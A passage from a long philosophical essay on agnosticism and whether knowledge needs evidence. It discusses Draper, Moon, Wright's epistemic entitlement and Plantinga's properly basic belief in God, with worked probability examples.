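2. There is no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours either one.
3. So there is no firm basis for judging that either one is more probable than the other.
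4. So nobody knows that theism is true, and nobody knows that atheism is true.

He supports the first step by arguing that nobody can show that either claim is more specific. One could support the second by reviewing the evidence and finding it ambiguous. Draper suggests another way, based on the variety of views compatible with atheism. To find out how well atheism fits the evidence, we would have to work out how well each version of it fits, then average the results, giving more weight to the versions that were more probable beforehand. Nobody has attempted this calculation, and it looks prohibitively difficult.

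Draper's objection is that the third step doesn't follow from the first two, because we may know how theism compares with one version of atheism without knowing how it compares with atheism as a whole. He uses reductive physicalism, roughly the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Suppose that we have a firm basis for two comparisons. Before the evidence, theism is twice as probable as reductive physicalism. The evidence has a probability of 10% if reductive physicalism is true, but only 0.1% if theism is true. We know that the other versions of atheism make the evidence almost impossible, but we have no idea how probable they were beforehand. Both columns of this table then fit what we know:

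| | If other versions of atheism are improbable beforehand | If they are very probable beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Theism, before the evidence | 60% | 1% |
| Reductive physicalism, before the evidence | 30% | 0.5% |
| Other versions of atheism, before the evidence | 10% | 98.5% |
| What the evidence favours | Atheism, by 75 to 1 | Theism, by about 2 to 1 |
| Theism, after the evidence | About 2% | About 2% |

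Someone who can't tell which column is right doesn't know whether theism or atheism was more probable beforehand, or which of them the evidence favours, so Le Poidevin's first two steps are both true. But theism ends up with a probability of about 2% in either column, because the evidence turns a ratio of 2 to 1 in its favour into one of 50 to 1 against it. Theism would end up even lower if the other versions of atheism fitted the evidence better than we supposed. She therefore has a firm basis for judging theism improbable, and the third step is false.

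Theists probably can't use the same method. Theism is improbable if even one rival is much more probable, but for theism to be probable, it has to be more probable than all the versions of atheism combined. Draper concludes that Le Poidevin's first two steps may show that nobody knows theism is true without showing that nobody knows atheism is true.

The objection shows that the argument has a gap, not that atheism is probable. Showing that atheism is probable would require real evidence as one-sided as the invented figures, and an agnostic who finds the evidence ambiguous will usually think it ambiguous between theism and physicalism too. Le Poidevin could close the gap by adding the premise that we have no firm basis for judging any particular version of atheism much more probable than theism. He would then have to defend that premise against each serious version of atheism. His broad definition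 of theism would help, since evidence about suffering counts most clearly against a creator who is all-powerful and perfectly good.

The last step assumes that people can't know something unless they have a firm basis for judging it probable. Philosophers who think that belief in God can be properly basic (reasonable without being inferred from other beliefs) may reject this assumption. Even if nobody knows whether God exists, that alone does not show that everyone should suspend judgement, since many people reasonably believe things they would not claim to know.

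Similarly, one person's reasons for suspending judgement may not apply to everyone. Kenny was an agnostic because he found flaws in the arguments both for and against God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this might justify Kenny in suspending judgement without justifying the claim that no intelligent and well-informed person has a justified belief about God. To justify that claim, he would also need a reason to think that no one else has better arguments or evidence than he does.

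### Not knowing which way the evidence points

Kenny had assessed the arguments, but other people may be unable to tell whether the evidence favours theism, favours atheism or is roughly balanced. The philosopher Clement Dore claimed that if nobody knows which of these is true, theism, atheism and agnosticism are equally rational. Alan Brinton objected that suspending judgement is the most appropriate response when the state of the evidence is uncertain. Dore's *Reply to Professor Brinton* (1985) rejects that principle.

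Dore's view has some appeal, because each position would fit the evidence in one of the three cases. If the evidence favours theism, the agnostic has failed to follow it just as the atheist has. But suppose an accountant has all of a company's figures and hasn't added them up yet. The figures settle whether the company made a profit, a loss or neither, but she can't tell which. Nobody would say that believing it made a profit is as reasonable as waiting for the total.

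A simple calculation supports Brinton here. Suppose an agnostic thinks it equally likely that the evidence, properly weighed, makes God's existence 80%, 50% or 20% probable. Her confidence that God exists should be the average, 50%. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the right figure is 80%, a 10% chance that it is 50% and a 30% chance that it is 20%, the weighted average is still only 59%. She would need to be much surer of what the evidence shows before she could reasonably believe or deny that God exists.

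But Brinton's principle isn't true in general. Someone who thinks a hippogriff has a 1% chance of existing may not know whether a blurry photograph favours its existence by 2 to 1 or counts against it by 2 to 1. Her confidence should be about 2% in the first case and 0.5% in the second, so she can deny that the hippogriff exists without finding out which case is true. Uncertainty about the evidence calls for suspending judgement only if the possible answers would make a large enough difference to how confident she should be.

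Moser (2011), in *Undermining the case for evidential atheism*, raises a related worry that surprising evidence for God might still turn up. Some atheists hold that our overall available evidence, including evidence we are not yet aware of, supports denying that God exists. Moser argues that they can't give a good justification for this view while such evidence remains possible. He thinks agnosticism handles this problem better.

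Moser is right that nobody should claim to know what undiscovered evidence will show, but an atheist who relies on the evidence she has can already allow for surprises. Suppose she is 5% confident that God exists and thinks there is a 4% chance that she will one day meet evidence that would raise this to 80%. If she never meets such evidence, her confidence should fall to about 1.9%. The average of 80% and 1.9%, weighted by their probabilities, is the 5% she started with, so the possibility of a surprise gives her no reason to become more confident now. Surprising evidence could also turn up for the Loch Ness monster, and we don't suspend judgement about the monster for that reason.

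A theist could reply that God, unlike a monster, might have reasons to delay the evidence. That would weaken the argument from hiddenness, but it wouldn't make God's existence more probable than it was before anyone considered the lack of evidence.

### Awe, suffering and fairies

Jonbäck's *Default Agnosticism* defends agnosticism about a perfect God without requiring it of everyone. Jonbäck accepts Draper's low priors argument for people who have no inclination on the matter, and thinks they should deny that such a God exists until there is some evidence. But many people do have inclinations. The same person may feel inclined to believe in God when she looks up at the stars in awe, and to deny that he exists when she sees terrible and apparently pointless suffering. If she can't tell which inclination reflects how things are, Jonbäck thinks she may reasonably suspend judgement.

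Jonbäck borrows his method from Plantinga. It starts with clear examples of beliefs that are reasonable in certain circumstances and looks for principles that fit them, rather than starting with a general principle such as Ockham's razor or Morris's condition. For example, a person who seems to see something red may reasonably believe, without an argument, that there is something red in front of her. Jonbäck suggests that awe and the sight of suffering can affect people in a similarly direct way.

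He also sees an advantage in agnosticism. A theist has to explain why so many people don't share his inclination, and may say that sin has damaged their sense of God. An atheist may say that believers want a father figure. An agnostic who feels both inclinations doesn't need to explain why either side is wrong, and she suspends judgement partly because she has no such explanation.

Jonbäck argues that this agnosticism doesn't extend to fairies, because the same person has no inclination to believe in them. She can think that belief in fairies has no basis in reality and still be unsure whether belief in God has one. He considers the objection that somebody else could use his method to defend agnosticism about the Great Pumpkin, a being from the *Peanuts* comic strip who is supposed to appear every Halloween. He accepts that people with the right inclinations might be reasonable in suspending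 judgement about the Pumpkin, but says that the rest of us don't have to do the same.

The low prior that he grants to Draper is a problem for his defence. Suppose two equally reliable friends have just come from the high street, and one reports a zebra there while the other reports that there was none. Either report alone might settle the matter, but together they cancel out, and we should return to our earlier view that there is almost certainly no zebra. Likewise, if a perfect God had a probability of 2% beforehand, and awe and suffering are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the probability is still 2%. To raise it to 50%, the awe would have to outweigh the suffering as evidence by 49 to 1, and someone who found it that much weightier would hardly describe herself as torn.

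Jonbäck insists that these inclinations are not evidence from which the agnostic argues, so he might say that we shouldn't weigh them in this way. But then it is unclear why they should override a low prior. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal can still be strongly inclined to see one as longer, and she should go by the measurement. A better reply would be to withdraw the concession to Draper. An agnostic who thinks that nobody can say how probable a perfect God was to begin with has no low prior to return to when her inclinations cancel out.

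Whether agnosticism about fairies is permitted also depends on the person. Imagine a woman who grew up among people who spoke of fairies as neighbours. She senses a presence when she walks in the woods, but what she has learned about biology inclines her to deny that fairies exist. Because she has these two opposed inclinations, by Jonbäck's standard she may suspend judgement. Her friend from the city, who has read the same books but never sensed anything in the woods, should deny that fairies exist.

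## Whether knowledge always needs evidence

Oppy's strong agnostic could not explain why we may believe that other people have minds, since the hypothesis that they are unfeeling machines fits their behaviour equally well. Most of us would say we know that other people have minds. If we do, either our evidence is better than it looks or some knowledge doesn't depend on evidence. The *evidence thesis* rules out the second option, because it holds that a person knows something only if she believes it on the basis of evidence. If the thesis is true, nobody can know that a claim is true when nothing supports it.

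### Evidentialism

People who accept the evidence thesis usually also accept *evidentialism*, a theory of justification that the American philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defined in 1985. As Perrine (2018) explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, they held that a person is justified in believing a claim, denying it or suspending judgement about it at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. On this view, two people with the same evidence are justified in believing the same things.

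Unlike Clifford's rule, evidentialism settles when a person should suspend judgement, as with the storm on Jupiter. But evidentialists needn't demand an opinion on every question. *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* argues that only a person who wants to work out the answer, or has a duty to, ought to adopt the attitude that fits her evidence.

Evidentialists usually add that knowledge requires justified belief, and that the belief must rest on the evidence. A detective may have excellent evidence that the butler is guilty. If she ignores it and believes he is guilty because a fortune-teller said so, she doesn't know that he is.

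Conee and Feldman count experiences as evidence, so the thesis that knowledge always needs evidence requires less than it may seem to. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain doesn't need an argument or a document to know that it is raining, because the way things look to her is evidence. A headache is also evidence that one's head hurts. A counterexample to the thesis would have to be knowledge that isn't based on any evidence, including experience.

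### What people know while they sleep

Andrew Moon (2012) offers such a case against the evidence thesis in *Knowing Without Evidence*. A student called Tim meets the law of noncontradiction in his first logic course. The law says that a claim and its negation are never both true. It seems clearly right to Tim, so he believes it, and then he falls into a dreamless sleep. He still knows the law, just as sleeping people still know their own names. But the law no longer *seems* true to him, because nothing seems true to him while he sleeps dreamlessly. Moon concludes that Tim knows the law without believing it on the basis of evidence.

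One can avoid this conclusion by denying that Tim knows anything until he wakes up. But the same problem arises for people who are awake, since they aren't thinking about most of what they know. Feldman once proposed that a person's evidence consists only of what she is currently thinking about. Perrine objects that, on this view, he would stop knowing that he lives in China whenever he thought about something else. Feldman could reply that he still knows it "dispositionally". Perrine answers that if dispositional knowledge is real knowledge, he knows something that doesn't fit his present evidence, and if it isn't, people know very little at any given moment.

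In a later paper, *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Sleep*, Moon adds the case of Connie, who has many justified beliefs about a man called Max, including that he wants to kill her. She sees him in a shop, thinks only "That's Max; I had better get out of here", and leaves. Her decision is reasonable because of beliefs that never came to mind. Someone with the same conscious thoughts but without those beliefs would have had no reason to leave. If unconscious beliefs can justify a decision, it is hard to see why they should stop being justified when Connie falls asleep.

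Kevin McCain defends the evidence thesis in *No Knowledge without Evidence* (2015), where he argues that Tim is not a counterexample. According to Moon, McCain's reply is that the sleeping Tim's evidence consists of mental states that store the law in a way that explains why he would recall it as something he knows and not as something he merely believes. Conee and Feldman gave a similar answer to a similar case, saying that the evidence is the person's *disposition* to recall the claim as known.

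Moon doubts that McCain's stored states both exist and serve as Tim's evidence. He also objects that a belief rests on evidence only if the evidence helps to cause or sustain it, and a disposition that nothing has triggered doesn't seem to cause anything. He then argues that evidentialists can't hold all of the following:

1. A justified belief always rests on evidence.
2. Only a person's mental states at a given time justify her beliefs at that time.
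3. All evidence ultimately comes from experience.
4. People have justified beliefs during dreamless sleep.

If Tim's belief is justified at two o'clock, it must rest on evidence he has then. That evidence must come from an experience he is having at the time, but he isn't having any experiences.

It seems easiest for an evidentialist to give up the claim that only present mental states count. They could then say that Tim's belief rests on how the law struck him before he fell asleep. In 2012 Moon considered a weaker evidence thesis of this kind, which requires only that the belief rested on evidence at a suitable earlier time. He also considered limiting the thesis to conscious knowledge, or requiring only that the belief *could* rest on evidence. He thought all three versions faced serious objections. For example, limiting the thesis to conscious knowledge has the odd result that a belief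 could lose its justification merely by coming to mind.

Even if Moon is right, Tim's case shows only that a person can go on knowing something when her evidence is no longer present. Tim had evidence when he learned the law, so the case doesn't show that anyone can come to know something without evidence.

The dispute also affects what it means to have *no* evidence. McCain proposes that the only evidence a person has on a question is what she is aware of or would be disposed to bring to mind when she considered it. This excludes a memory that only years of therapy could recover. But Perrine imagines a racist psychologist who has done sound studies of how children develop. When he asks himself why he believes their conclusion, he thinks of his prejudices and not of the studies. On McCain's account, the studies aren't part of his evidence, although he could summarise them for a court whenever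 asked. Someone who can't think of any evidence for a belief may therefore still have some.

### Forgotten evidence

People also lose their evidence permanently. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2017) says he believes that fainting goats exist but can't remember how he learned of them. Unlike Tim, he is awake and may be thinking about goats. Most people are in the same position with much of what they learned at school.

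A popular explanation, which Frise calls preservationism, is that memory preserves justification along with belief. If a person had good evidence when she formed a belief and has kept the belief ever since, she remains justified even if she no longer has the evidence, unless she learns something that counts against the belief.

Frise objects by comparing Smith, who learned something a few weeks ago and has forgotten how he learned it, with an exact mental duplicate who came into existence at noon today. If the duplicate's beliefs are as justified as Smith's, memory can't have preserved their justification, because the duplicate has no past. If they are less justified, two people can be alike in every mental respect and still differ in what they are justified in believing, which many philosophers find implausible.

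The objection is weaker when the topic is knowledge. Suppose Smith and his duplicate both believe that there are fainting goats. The duplicate has never had any contact with goats or with anyone who has seen one, so his belief is true only by luck. Smith's belief goes back to a reliable report. Their pasts can therefore affect what they know, even if the two men are equally reasonable.

Evidentialists can also say that Frise still has evidence. When he thinks of fainting goats, they come to mind as something he knows rather than something he made up, and this sort of memory is usually right. He grants that people have some indirect evidence of this kind for anything they believe, since they have reason to think that most of their beliefs are justified. This preserves the evidence thesis, but his evidence is then about himself instead of goats. It also depends on trusting memory, because he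 can know that his memory has usually been right only by remembering the times he checked.

Another of Frise's cases shows the difference between present evidence and past sources. Brown came to believe something she read in a history textbook and later forgot where she had read it. Today she discovers that the textbook is mostly false. Since she doesn't connect the book with her belief, it may still seem well supported to her. But the belief came from a bad source, so even if it is true, it is doubtful that she knows it.

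### Reliabilism and the clairvoyant

According to the version of reliabilism that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight. The believer doesn't need evidence that the process is reliable. Memory is conditionally reliable, which means that it usually produces true beliefs if the beliefs that go into it are true. If 95% of a newspaper's claims about goats are true, and memory retains 98% of those truths correctly, about 93% of the claims will leave readers with a true belief, even if they forget where they read them.

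Reliabilism can explain how Tim knows the law of noncontradiction in his sleep and how Frise knows about the goats. It also explains how a dog or a small child can know where the food is without being able to assess any evidence.

In 1980 Laurence BonJour raised the standard objection to reliabilism. He imagined Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly but without any evidence, that the President is in New York City. Reliabilism seems to imply that Norman knows where the President is. BonJour thought the belief was irrational, because from Norman's own point of view it was no better than a hunch.

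Goldman replied in 1986 with an argument from absence of evidence. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed that beliefs kept popping into his head and turning out to be true. He hasn't noticed this, so he has good reason to think he isn't clairvoyant. That reason is a *defeater*, which removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Goldman's reply meets Morris's condition, since Norman would probably have evidence of his power if he had it.

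The reply doesn't work if Norman's power began this morning. He would have no record of successes whether or not he was clairvoyant, so the lack of one isn't evidence either way. Most people would probably still say that he doesn't know where the President is. A reliabilist could answer that someone who sees for the first time has no record of successes either. But she at least has visual experiences, while Norman just finds himself with a belief.

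Norman's case is a good reason to doubt that reliability is enough for knowledge, but he may lack something other than evidence, such as a faculty that works as it should or some sign that distinguishes his belief from a guess. Plantinga's defence of properly basic belief in God relies on an answer of this kind.

### Knowing by looking

Littlejohn, in *Do you see what I know?*, argues that even ordinary perceptual knowledge need not rest on evidence. He thinks of evidence as facts or propositions that can serve as premises in reasoning. Someone who wonders how infection rates have changed over the past month needs evidence of this kind, because she can't tell just by looking around. But she can tell "straight off" that her legs are crossed. The argument is roughly this:

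1. A person who comes to know something by believing it has not violated any standard for belief.
2. People can come to know some things without having any prior evidence for them.
3. So people can believe some things without prior evidence and without violating any standard.
4. A belief that violates no standard is justified.
5. So some beliefs are justified without evidence.

An evidentialist will reject the second step and say that the feeling in her legs is her evidence. Littlejohn replies that an experience can't provide a premise. Suppose someone looks at Agnes's blue eyes. If the experience doesn't commit him to their being blue, he could have it and remain agnostic about their colour, so he couldn't yet use "her eyes are blue" as a reason for concluding anything. If it does commit him, it is already a belief, so it can't come before the belief and support it.

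This is a good argument against treating experiences as premises, but Conee and Feldman can say that an experience supports a belief without being a premise. Both sides agree that he has to see Agnes's eyes to know their colour in this way, but they disagree about whether to call what he gets from seeing them "evidence". Littlejohn's argument therefore doesn't help someone who believes, without having counted or perceived anything, that the number of stars is even.

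The British philosopher Timothy Williamson uses "evidence" in another sense, holding that a person's evidence is everything she knows. In *Knowledge First*, he criticises the idea that evidence consists of how things appear. A long series of patches can change from red to yellow in steps too small to notice. If appearances that nobody could tell apart always justified the same beliefs, each patch would justify the same beliefs as the next, and so the first would justify the same beliefs as the last, which is absurd. The principle could be limited to appearances that are *exactly* the same, but Williamson then asks why justification should depend so closely on appearances at all.

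If evidence is knowledge, everything a person knows is part of her evidence, so she can't know something without having evidence for it. Tim has conclusive evidence for the law of noncontradiction even while asleep, because the law itself is part of his evidence. But this doesn't establish the evidence thesis in its usual sense, since he can't have come to believe the law on the basis of already knowing it. Littlejohn makes the same point about someone who comes to know that she is sitting on a rug. She then has evidence that guarantees she is sitting on one, but she has that evidence only because she knows it.

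On Williamson's view, if someone knows a claim, there is evidence for it, whether or not she can show that evidence to anyone else. A critic who says there is no evidence for the claim would therefore have to show that nobody knows it, and couldn't use the lack of evidence to show this without arguing in a circle.

### Hands and the external world

Some claims seem to come before all our evidence. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls them *cornerstones* in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He uses "warrant" for whatever makes it rational to hold a claim. A claim is a cornerstone for an area of thought if, without warrant for it, we could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. "There is a material world" is a cornerstone for beliefs about tables and trees, and "There are minds besides my own" is one for beliefs about what other people feel.

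Wright discusses a sceptical argument about three claims:

- *Experience:* It looks and feels to me exactly as if I have two hands.
- *Hands:* I have two hands.
- *External world:* There is a material world.

The sceptic says that my only evidence for Hands is Experience. But Experience supports Hands only if I already have warrant for External World, since in a world without matter an impression of hands would not be evidence of hands. And I can get evidence for External World only by inferring it from claims such as Hands. This is circular, so the sceptic concludes that I have no warrant for either claim. Similar arguments apply to other minds, the past and the laws of nature.

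Wright accepts most of this. He grants that we can't get evidence for External World, but points out that the sceptic needs to show that we have no *warrant* for it. These are the same only if all warrant comes from evidence. Wright suggests that there is another kind, *entitlement*, which doesn't require evidence. (Tyler Burge uses the same word, in a different sense, for our right to rely on what other people tell us.)

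To see why there might be entitlements, suppose I count the books on a shelf and get 26. I have taken for granted that my eyes are working, that I haven't lost count, and that books don't pop in and out of existence. I could have my eyes tested, but then I would have to rely on my eyes to read the optician's report. If I had to check everything I relied on, every check would need another check, and I could never finish counting. Wright concludes that we may rely on a presupposition of an inquiry if two conditions hold:

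1. We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

"I am not dreaming" appears to satisfy both conditions. Any test I carried out might be part of the dream. The sceptic concludes that I have no right to dismiss the possibility that I am dreaming, while Wright concludes that I may dismiss it without a test.

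### Why Wright speaks of acceptance

Wright describes entitlement as a right to *accept* a claim, which includes relying on it in thought and action. He grants his critics that belief may be an attitude that only evidence can make rational, so he doesn't say that we know there is a material world, or even that we are entitled to *believe* it.

One way to accept a claim is to act as if it were true. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island with nothing to eat but strange fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is safe, but he should eat it, because he will die otherwise. He can eat it while thinking it may well be poisonous.

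This kind of acceptance is too weak for cornerstones. If I am undecided about whether my eyes work, I can't rationally come to believe that it is snowing because I seem to see snow. I can conclude only that, if my eyes work, it is snowing. Wright therefore says that we must *trust* the cornerstones. Trust means relying on them without doubt, which distinguishes it from suspending judgement. Unlike ordinary belief, it doesn't have to be based on evidence.

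A reliabilist may find all this unnecessary. On that view, if there is a material world and our senses are reliable, we know that we have hands, whatever the sceptic says. Wright replies that the sceptic is challenging our right to *claim* such knowledge, and the reliabilist has not shown that we may claim our senses are reliable. This seems a fair reply, but someone who only wants to know whether knowledge requires evidence can accept the reliabilist's answer even if this has not been shown.

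### The leaching problem

Wright wants to combine mere trust in External World with evidence-based knowledge of Hands. The difficulty is that Hands entails External World, since hands are material things. As with any claim that follows from another,

$$P(\text{Hands}) \leq P(\text{External World})$$

If External World has a probability of 0.7, Hands can't have a probability above 0.7, which is far too low for knowledge. The risk we take in trusting the cornerstone seems to leach upwards into the beliefs that depend on it, a problem Wright compares to rising damp.

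In 2004 Wright answered that the risk affects only the claim *that we know* we have hands. If there is in fact a material world, our experience may be excellent evidence for Hands, and we may know it, but we can't know that we know it.

This answer makes the risk look smaller than it is if risk is a matter of probability, as Moretti and Wright, in *Epistemic Entitlement, Epistemic Risk and Leaching*, acknowledge. They use a theorem that Roger White published in 2006. Let Demon be the hypothesis that there is no material world and that a demon is making it seem to me that I have hands. If Demon has some probability above zero, and I was not certain beforehand to have the experience, then

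$$P(\text{Hands} \mid \text{Experience}) < P(\text{not-Demon})$$

If Demon is true, the experience is certain to occur, so having the experience makes Demon slightly more probable and its denial slightly less probable. Hands entails that Demon is false, so Hands can't be more probable than the denial of Demon.

Suppose I start by giving not-Demon a probability of 0.7. Out of 100 possible cases, they might divide as follows:

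| | Cases | Cases in which I seem to have hands |
|---|---|---|
| Demon | 30 | 30 |
| Material world, and I have hands | 60 | 60 |
| Material world, no hands, but a convincing illusion of them | 1 | 1 |
| Material world, no hands and no illusion | 9 | 0 |

I seem to have hands in 91 cases and really have them in 60 of those. Looking at my hands therefore raises the probability of Hands only from 60% to about 66%. Better eyesight wouldn't help, because the figure must stay below 70%.

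The theorem requires a hypothesis like Demon, which predicts exactly the experience I have. Moretti and Wright note that it doesn't apply if the rival is "There is no material world". Suppose this rival has a probability of 30%, but only 1% of worlds without matter would contain an experience of hands. When I look, only 0.3 of the 30 cases remain, and the probability of Hands rises to about 98%. So the probability of Hands is limited to 70% only *before* I look, because the experience also raises the probability of External World. The sceptic has to argue that a hand-faking demon in particular is highly probable, which is much harder to accept than a general doubt about matter.

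Moretti and Wright offer two answers for someone who agrees with the sceptic that the evidence alone supports that high probability. One is that an entitlement permits us to treat the cornerstone as certain. Demon then has a probability of 0, and I have hands in 60 of the remaining 61 cases, or about 98%. The other is that it permits us to *ignore* Demon by leaving it out of the calculation, which gives the same figure. People already ignore such possibilities. A philosopher who has just lectured on Descartes and can't find her car in an airport car park may worry about her memory, but she doesn't consider that she may never have had a car because there are no material things.

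They find the second answer more promising but don't commit to it. It also fits better with Wright's first condition, under which an entitlement ends if we get sufficient reason to think the cornerstone false. Someone who has only ignored Demon can start considering it, whereas someone who had given it a probability of 0 could never raise that probability by Bayes' theorem, as Hájek pointed out about agnostics whose range includes 0. But neither answer gives the sceptic a reason to think that Demon is improbable. Both answers show only that we can consistently be confident about our hands if we are entitled to the cornerstone, and Wright still has to show that we are.

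### Turning entitlement into justification

The opposite problem is *alchemy*. Suppose my experience justifies me in believing that I have hands. I can then infer External World, the claim that there is a material world. If justification carries over from a claim to whatever we deduce from it, I now have evidence-based justification for External World, which Wright conceded nobody could get.

Wright answers that evidence for a claim isn't always evidence for what follows from it. At the zoo, an animal's stripes are evidence that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted with stripes. But the stripes are no evidence against a painted mule, which would have them too. The table gives a similar result. Before I looked, not-Demon was true in 70 of the 100 cases. Among the 91 in which I seem to have hands, it is true in 61, or about 67%. The experience has made Hands more probable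 and not-Demon *less* probable, so it would be strange to cite the experience as support for not-Demon.

Critics disagree about how serious a problem alchemy would be. *On Epistemic Alchemy* questions Wright's answer and suggests that turning entitlement into justification may be unobjectionable. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* argues that Wright was wrong to think that one solution would deal with both alchemy and leaching. Alchemy carries justification from Hands to External World. Leaching carries risk the other way, so an argument that stops alchemy may not stop leaching, or vice versa.

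### Why entitlement does not cover everything

Wright argues that being entitled to trust some claims without evidence does not entitle us to trust any claim we like. He gives the example of a man who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling dice for each runner. The man's project presupposes that his method works, but he is not entitled to trust it. The method fails Wright's second condition because anyone can compare the dice with the results, and watching a race depends on presuppositions that are more secure than the man's. It also fails the first condition because we have plenty of reason to think it is useless.

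Most unsupported claims fail at an earlier step, because no inquiry depends on them. If I have no warrant for saying that there is a hippogriff near Vega or a storm on Jupiter, I can still count books and study planets, and my beliefs about them are no less warranted.

A harder case is a supposed faculty that nobody can check. Suppose a woman says she receives thoughts from the hippogriff. We can't compare these thoughts with the facts, and any test she proposed might have to rely on the same faculty. Wright discusses a similar worry about philosophers who claim special insight into other possible worlds. He answers that this kind of entitlement covers at most the proper working of a faculty whose subject matter is not in question, and doesn't entitle anyone to hold that the subject matter exists. So the woman can't use it to establish that the hippogriff exists.

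Wright's difficulty is that the same restriction excludes External World. The problem with "There is a material world" is that nobody knows how to check it at all, not that checking it would lead to an endless series of further checks. Wright also considers an argument like Crusoe's, that relying on our senses is our best chance of learning about material things, but finds that it assumes there are such things. A third kind of entitlement covers whatever we must assume to make rational decisions. That may include laws of nature, but it doesn't obviously include matter or other minds.

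Wright can only sketch a fourth kind of entitlement that might fill the gap. We may need some idea of what exists beyond what we now perceive in order to think of our experience as experience of something independent of it. If so, we would be entitled to such an idea. He admits that this would permit belief in matter without requiring it, and asks what would prevent an entitlement to "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods". He could reply that we don't need wood spirits because we can already think about an independent world without them. But people who had always understood the world in terms of spirits might say the same about matter. Wright has good reasons to refuse entitlement to the dice and the hippogriff, but he has not yet shown that belief in the material world meets the conditions he used to exclude them.

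## When a disputed claim can be known without evidence

Hardly anyone sincerely doubts that there is a material world, so people who believe this without evidence rarely meet an opponent, but believers in God often do. Suppose a woman believes in God but has no argument to offer, and her neighbour denies that God exists. Whether or not she knows that she is right, a listener who has only heard the two of them talk is in a different position and may have to reach a different verdict.

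### Beliefs that rest on no other belief

A belief is *basic* for a person if she doesn't hold it on the basis of her other beliefs. Most people believe that 72 × 71 = 5,112 only after working it out from simpler products, but they don't infer 2 + 1 = 3 from anything. A belief is *properly* basic if it is also reasonable to hold it this way. In *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?* (1981), Plantinga argued that belief in God can be properly basic. A person could then reasonably believe in God even if she knew of no good argument for God's existence, and even if there were none.

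Plantinga thought that people who demand evidence for God usually rely on *classical foundationalism*. In its modern form, this view holds that a belief is properly basic only if it is self-evident, like 2 + 1 = 3, or if the person can't be wrong about it, as with her belief that she is in pain. Every other belief needs support from these. Plantinga objected that the rule fails its own test, because it isn't self-evident, people can be wrong about it, and nobody has derived it from beliefs that pass. It also rules out as improper many ordinary beliefs that people don't infer from anything, such as a man's memory that he had breakfast or someone's belief, on seeing a friend, that the friend is angry.

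These beliefs still have grounds. If a person seems to see a tree, she is justified in believing that she sees one, provided nothing is wrong. But if she knows she is wearing rose-coloured glasses, the fact that a wall looks pink no longer justifies her in believing that it is pink. Plantinga thinks belief in God has the same kind of grounds. A person may look at the night sky and find herself believing that God made it, or confess to something shameful and believe that God forgives her. Strictly speaking, these specific beliefs are the properly basic ones. The belief that God exists follows directly from them, just as "there are trees" follows from "I see a tree".

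Plantinga uses "evidence" to mean other beliefs that support the one in question. Conee and Feldman also count experiences, so they could say that a woman who feels forgiven has evidence, and dispute only how good it is. Plantinga therefore disagrees with evidentialism less than he seems to. But this doesn't settle whether a feeling of forgiveness is connected with God the way the look of a tree is connected with trees.

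Plantinga doesn't offer a rule to replace the one he rejects. He would work one out from clear examples, the method that *Default Agnosticism* borrows from him, but he doesn't expect everyone to choose the same examples. Christians will include belief in God and followers of Bertrand Russell will not, but Plantinga says that the Christian community is responsible only to its own set. The method works well when people agree about the examples, but if the dispute is about one of them, each side will end up with a rule that fits its own examples.

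### Warranted if true

In a 2000 book, Plantinga turned from whether belief in God is reasonable to whether it has *warrant*, his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. On his account, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly in the kind of environment they were designed for, and if their design successfully aims at truth. This requires more than reliability, so Plantinga can deny that the clairvoyant Norman knows where the President is.

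He borrows from John Calvin the idea of a sense of the divine that produces belief in God when people look at the stars or feel guilty. If God exists and made us, he would probably want us to know him and would have given us a faculty like this, so belief in him probably has warrant. If there is no God, the belief more likely comes from wishful thinking, as Freud supposed, or from a disordered society, as Marx did. *The de Jure Question is not Independent of the de Facto Question*, a section of the same book, concludes that critics can't claim to have no idea whether God exists and yet know that believing in him is irrational. They have to argue that the belief is false, for instance by appealing to the evil in the world.

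This conclusion is slightly too strong, as *A Probabilistic Defense of Proper De Jure Objections to Theism* (Barnett 2017) shows with an example. There are 18 equally likely cases, and God exists in nine of them. Belief in God has warrant in seven of those nine, and in one of the nine where God doesn't exist. So the belief probably has warrant if God exists, but it has warrant in only eight of the 18 cases, or 44%. An agnostic who is at 50% about God can therefore think that belief in God probably lacks warrant, without thinking that God probably doesn't exist.

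An agnostic can't go much further than this mild doubt, however. If $W$ is the claim that the belief has warrant and $G$ the claim that God exists, then

$$P(W) = P(W \mid G)\,P(G) + P(W \mid \text{not-}G)\,P(\text{not-}G)$$

Suppose the belief has a 90% chance of having warrant if God exists and a 2% chance if he doesn't. To be 90% sure that it lacks warrant, a critic has to be about 91% sure that there is no God. So anyone who accepts Plantinga's link between truth and warrant can doubt that the belief has warrant while suspending judgement about God, but can't confidently deny that it has warrant without confidently denying that God exists.

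A critic can also attack the link between God's existence and our knowledge of him. Barnett mentions that God might value free choice or faith too highly to guarantee us this knowledge. And even if some people do know God, a particular person may believe only out of wishful thinking or loyalty to a tradition. The psychologist Justin Barrett has suggested that people are too quick to detect agents, because a false alarm about a tiger does little harm while missing a real one may be fatal. If belief in God came from this tendency alone, its source would be one that often raises false alarms. A theist can answer that God might have chosen to reach us this way. That is possible, but people have believed in many incompatible gods, so whatever produced these beliefs has usually been wrong about the details, even if there is a God.

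Plantinga's defence gives nobody else a reason to believe in God. A detective can agree with a witness who says, "If I really saw the butler do it, then I know he did it", and still be undecided about whether the butler did it. Plantinga accepts this, and says that he isn't arguing that Christian beliefs are true. Richard Swinburne complained that Plantinga leaves unanswered the question that worries atheists and many theists, which is whether those beliefs are probably true given our evidence. Swinburne is right that most people want to know this, but Plantinga did not claim to answer it.

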